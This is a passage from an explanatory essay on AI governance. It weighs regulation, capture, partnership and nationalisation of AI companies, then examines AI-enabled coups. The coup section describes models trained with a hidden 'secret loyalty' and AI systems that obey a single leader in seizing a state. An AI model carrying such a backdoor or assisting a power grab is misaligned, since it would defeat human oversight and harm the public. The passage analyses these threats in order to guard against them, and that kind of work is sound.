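There is strong evidence that companies exploit the idea of a race with China, and weaker evidence that China isn't racing. The first finding matters for regulation whether or not China is racing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how talk of an arms race has led American politicians to give up domestic rules. Officials who hear that a safety rule would hand victory to China should ask for evidence about that particular rule, since a requirement to report accidents would slow a company far less than a cap on training.

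### Independence, capture, partnership and nationalisation

A government can regulate **independent companies** from outside, as it does airlines. Its officials have no stake in any company's success, and a company can challenge a bad decision in court, as Anthropic did. The weakness is that the government has to find out what is happening inside laboratories that have reasons to hide it. The companies will also keep racing unless the rules limit how fast they develop AI.

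**Regulatory capture** means that an industry controls the people who are supposed to regulate it. The economist George Stigler explained in 1971 why this happens so often. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and benefit 300 million people by $100 each. The public would gain $30 billion, six times what the companies would lose. But blocking the rule is worth up to $1 billion to each company, and hardly anybody will spend a week campaigning for $100.

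AI companies have the money to influence elections. According to Transformer, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. Bremmer's more extreme example is Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, then received power over the agencies that regulated his companies. Bremmer called this a "leveraged buyout" of the government. But Musk and Trump fell out publicly in June 2025, and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies.

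Captured regulators may tighten rules as well as weaken them, because large companies may welcome an expensive licence that keeps smaller rivals out. This could make AI safer if companies raced less hard with fewer competitors. But the companies would choose the rules to protect their market share, so any safety benefit would be accidental.

In a **public-private partnership**, the government buys AI from companies, tests it with them and helps them get chips and electricity. Officials learn much more about the technology this way, but they also become customers, who may want a powerful model more than a safe one. The US Atomic Energy Commission had this problem with nuclear power because it had to both promote and regulate the industry, until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. An AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, could face the same conflict.

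**Nationalisation**, in which the state takes ownership of the companies, would end the race among them and leave a treaty with fewer parties to control. Most experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey expected it to reduce the number of actors able to build frontier AI. It would be expensive, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay the owners. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic hoped to reach $2 trillion. At those valuations, buying both companies would cost about half of a year's federal spending.

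A president could try to take control of AI companies without buying them, for example through the Defense Production Act, but the courts might rule against it. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months.

State ownership doesn't guarantee safety either. In December 1949 the US government's plutonium factory at Hanford, in Washington state, deliberately released a cloud of radioactive iodine in a secret experiment. People living nearby found out in 1986. A nationalised AI project would probably be just as secretive, and foreign governments would have more reason to fear it than they would a commercial laboratory. Nationalisation could end a race between American companies but intensify the one with China.

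### Could a few people seize a state?

Nationalisation would also put the most powerful AI under the control of one government, and perhaps of one person. Conversely, Segal warns that a laboratory with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power itself. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examine both possibilities in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

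Seizing a state has always required many people's cooperation. In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow, but their elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI model replaced them and all made the same decision, with a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obeyed would be 90 per cent.

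Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A company's leader or a spy could train a model to have a secret loyalty that would remain after the government installed the model in its own systems. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

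These dangers are still some way off. A government would first have to give AI control over much of its army and administration, and Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet be trusted to fight without human supervision. The plotters would also have to keep factories and power stations running while the public resisted. If several companies had similarly capable AI, those outside the plot could help defend the state. That defence would disappear if one company's AI became far better than the rest or the government merged all the companies.

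A seizure of power would be most dangerous in a unipolar world. When a small country suffers a coup, its neighbours can apply sanctions or shelter its opponents. Other countries could do little about a coup in a state that had already disarmed its rivals, so the risk of lock-in would depend on that state's internal safeguards.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train their models to refuse to help with a coup, that independent experts check models for secret loyalties, and that no single person be able to direct a large number of AI systems without oversight. The training would create the problem the appeals court saw in Anthropic's case, because a model that refuses some orders limits what its government can do. A model that obeys every order would be worse, since its safety would depend entirely on who gave the orders. Congress could write the limits on military and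 domestic use into law, so that neither a president nor a chief executive could remove them alone.
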